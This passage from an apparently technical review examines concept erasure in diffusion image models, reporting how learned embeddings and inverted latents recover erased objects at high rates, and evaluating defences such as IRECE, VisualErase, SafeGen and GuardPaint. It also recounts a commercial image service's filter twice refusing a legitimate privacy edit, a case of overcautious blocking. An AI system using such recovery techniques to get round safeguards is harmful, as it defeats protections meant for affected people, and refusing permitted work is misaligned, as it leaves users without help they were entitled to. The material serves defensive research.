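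To turn a Van Gogh painting into a realistic scene, a model trained with VisualErase must still detect the features that mark his style, so a zero here doesn't mean that the method has removed the style from the model. VisualErase comes closer than earlier methods to Das and colleagues' standard of never producing the concept by training the model to produce something else when the concept appears.

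### Fresh noise in the right place

Weng and colleagues designed IRECE after measuring how badly three erasure methods, ESD, UCE and Receler, handled inverted latents. Receler trains small add-ons against adversarial prompts. The team's benchmark covers ten everyday objects, including trucks, cats and airplanes, with 150 generated pictures of each. When the prompt named an erased object, the object appeared in between 15 and 27 percent of images, depending on the method. Embeddings learned on the erased models raised that rate to 91 percent for ESD, 90 percent for UCE and 56 percent for Receler. Inverted latents with an empty prompt raised it above 92 percent for all three.

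IRECE denoises with the erased model as usual until timestep 781 of 1,000, which comes after 10 of 50 sampling steps. It then computes cross-attention maps for the erased concept's name, sums them across layers, and marks every location above a threshold. It replaces the latent at those locations with fresh random noise, and the erased model finishes the image. The table gives the share of outputs containing the object when the prompt was empty.

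| Method | Erased model inverts the picture | With IRECE | Original model inverts the picture | With IRECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.9% | 35.1% | 57.3% | 29.0% |
| UCE | 94.9% | 54.5% | 95.2% | 54.7% |
| Receler | 94.4% | 42.2% | 79.0% | 37.9% |

The columns without IRECE approximate the swap between models suggested earlier for DDPM inversion. UCE scores the same whichever model inverts the picture, as expected if it barely changes the response to an empty prompt. ESD falls to 57.3 percent, and to 30 percent for trucks, so it seems to have changed how the model handles pictures without words. But when Stable Diffusion 1.5 inverted the pictures instead of 1.4, ESD returned to 89.9 percent and UCE fell to 78.1 percent, which complicates this reading. Weng and colleagues suggest that such latents lie outside the region where the erasure learned to suppress the concept, but this doesn't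 explain why UCE's score fell.

IRECE destroys the information that inversion stored in the noise, which in effect turns the rest of the run into inpainting with a noisy view of the surroundings. An object that returns afterwards is better evidence of recovery than one that returns from an intact inverted latent, but it isn't conclusive, because the mask may miss part of the object and the surroundings may suggest the object. With ESD, trucks fell from 91 to 9 percent, while automobiles fell only from 98 to 63 percent. Running IRECE on the original model would have shown how much of what remained depends on the erasure.

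IRECE needs a model that can still locate the object by name. In the main description, it takes the attention maps from the unerased model, but in the published algorithm, it uses the erased model's own maps when that model also did the inversion. Using the unerased model means keeping a copy of the knowledge that the erasure was supposed to remove. Using the erased model's maps may fail for a method such as UCE, which changes what the name activates.

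The timing would also be a problem in ordinary image-to-image translation. At Hugging Face's default strength of 0.8, step 781 is the first step the model runs. At a strength of 0.5, denoising starts near step 500, so IRECE would never act. It could intervene later, but Weng and colleagues found that late interventions leave blending artifacts and parts of the object. This is probably in part because pure noise is too noisy for a latent that should already contain much of the picture. A lower threshold removes more of the object but also more of its surroundings. Weng and colleagues show these trade-offs in sample images and give no measurements of image quality after IRECE.

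### What resistance costs

A good denoiser restores any image it is given, which makes it useful for editing. To resist supplied images, an erasure method has to prevent the denoiser from restoring the erased concept without degrading similar ones. Noise makes this hard because it obscures the differences between them. In the earlier example, the latents of a garbage truck and an ordinary truck differ by one unit in each of 400 numbers. An ideal detector set to catch 99 percent of garbage trucks would also flag about 0.5 percent of ordinary trucks at strength 0.75 and nearly half at strength 0.9.

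The harm from these mistakes depends on the replacement. If a model mistakes an ordinary truck for a garbage truck, replacing it with another ordinary truck does little damage, but replacing it with a mosaic would ruin the picture. This favors VisualErase's counterparts over SafeGen's mosaics, at least when the counterpart is close to what the user supplied. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SafeGen can censor nude sculptures, and found that adding images of them to the harmless training set helped.

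Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, measured the cost to related concepts when the input is text. They represent a concept as the region that its prompts occupy among the model's cross-attention activations. The entanglement coefficient $\kappa$ is the share of that region which other concepts also occupy. They estimate it at 0.89 for dogs, 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles. Their main theorem states that

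$$\gamma \ge \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the erased concept, $\gamma$ limits the average change in activations for other concepts, and $L$ is how quickly the chance of producing a concept can change as activations move. If concepts overlap, perfect erasure and perfect preservation can't both hold.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Its proof infers a share of all other concepts' prompts from a share of the target's region, and the two shares can be very different. For example, horses may overlap heavily with donkeys and ponies while most other prompts lie far away. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the formula. The table averages results over five targets and sets the original model's performance on other concepts at 100.

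| Method | Target successfully erased | Related concepts preserved | Unrelated concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| ESD | 80.7% | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| TRUST | 94.2% | 76.4 | 98.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| RECE | 99.4% | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 18.0 | 70.8 |

None of the 13 methods tested erased more than 90 percent of the target while preserving more than 80 percent of related concepts. TRUST, which limits training to neurons associated with the target, came closest. Much of STEREO's damage to related concepts comes from its method, since AdvUnlearn preserved far more of them at nearly the same level of erasure.

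Overlap also affects how many related concepts survive erasure. STEREO preserved only 2 percent of them after erasing dogs and 32 percent after erasing castles, which is still a heavy loss for a concept with little overlap. Wang and colleagues then tested four methods on five more targets, with $\kappa$ from 0.37 to 0.83. Average preservation fell only from 65.0 to 58.8 percent, which suggests that overlap matters less than the STEREO figures alone would indicate.

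These measurements all use text prompts for objects, so they don't cover styles, real people or nudity, or show how well an erased model edits images. Accepting the tradeoff also doesn't guarantee resistance to image-based attacks, since a model erased with STEREO still generated the celebrity in 94 percent of cases under inversion.

VisualErase appears to harm general image quality much less. After erasing Van Gogh, its FID on everyday captions was 14.7, compared with 14.0 for the original model and 15.8 for STEREO. Without counterpart retention, it was 22.0. But everyday captions rarely mention other painters, and Xiang and colleagues report no test on related styles or on editing. It would be useful to add noise to paintings by Van Gogh and Monet at several strengths, then compare the images that VisualErase and the original model produce from them. If VisualErase also turned the Monets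 into realistic scenes, its resistance would have spread to a style it should preserve.

### Checking the pictures instead

Whatever concepts have been erased from the model, a service can also run a classifier on the picture a user supplies and on the one the model returns. An input check can stop a photograph of a forbidden subject before denoising starts. An output check is still necessary because the input check may find nothing in a masked or harmless starting picture.

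However, classifiers miss some explicit images. Li and colleagues asked 82 people to judge 100 images made from adversarial prompts under each of several safeguards. On average, participants considered 22 percent of the images explicit with Stable Diffusion's own safety filter, compared with 0.07 percent with SafeGen. The figure was 46 percent for a detector that covered nudity with a mosaic, partly because people disagreed about whether a mosaic was enough. Both filters are older, and stronger ones may miss less.

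Checking both the supplied picture and the output with the same classifier helps least when the two are nearly identical, because the classifier will probably miss the same things in both. Two different classifiers would give better protection but raise more false alarms.

False alarms are a problem for some detectors. In one test of VisualErase, NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases in which the strict evaluation found no recognizable nudity. False alarm rates also vary widely among prompt filters. According to *SafeGuider*, commercial services let through at least 96 percent of harmless prompts, while GuardT2I, an open-source filter, let through only 27 percent of one set and 52 percent of another.

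Xiang and colleagues ran into the same problem in September 2026 while preparing their training data. They asked a commercial GPT-based image service to make a celebrity's photograph unrecognizable. The output check rejected the first request, and the input check rejected a reworded one because it involved a public figure. The service blocked an edit meant to protect someone's identity, though a cautious service might accept such refusals.

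A check can also trigger a repair instead of a refusal, as AntiMirror does for faces. *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) makes such repairs during generation. A small separate network locates unsafe regions in intermediate images and has the model inpaint them, without changing the model's weights. The tests used five kinds of adversarial prompt on models including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX. The method could in principle also handle a supplied picture, since the network inspects the image itself, regardless of its source.

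AntiMirror, GuardPaint and IRECE offer no protection once the weights are public. Only changes to the weights, such as those made by SafeGen and VisualErase, remain in place. Further training can undo even these changes, so they only make the erased concept harder to recover.
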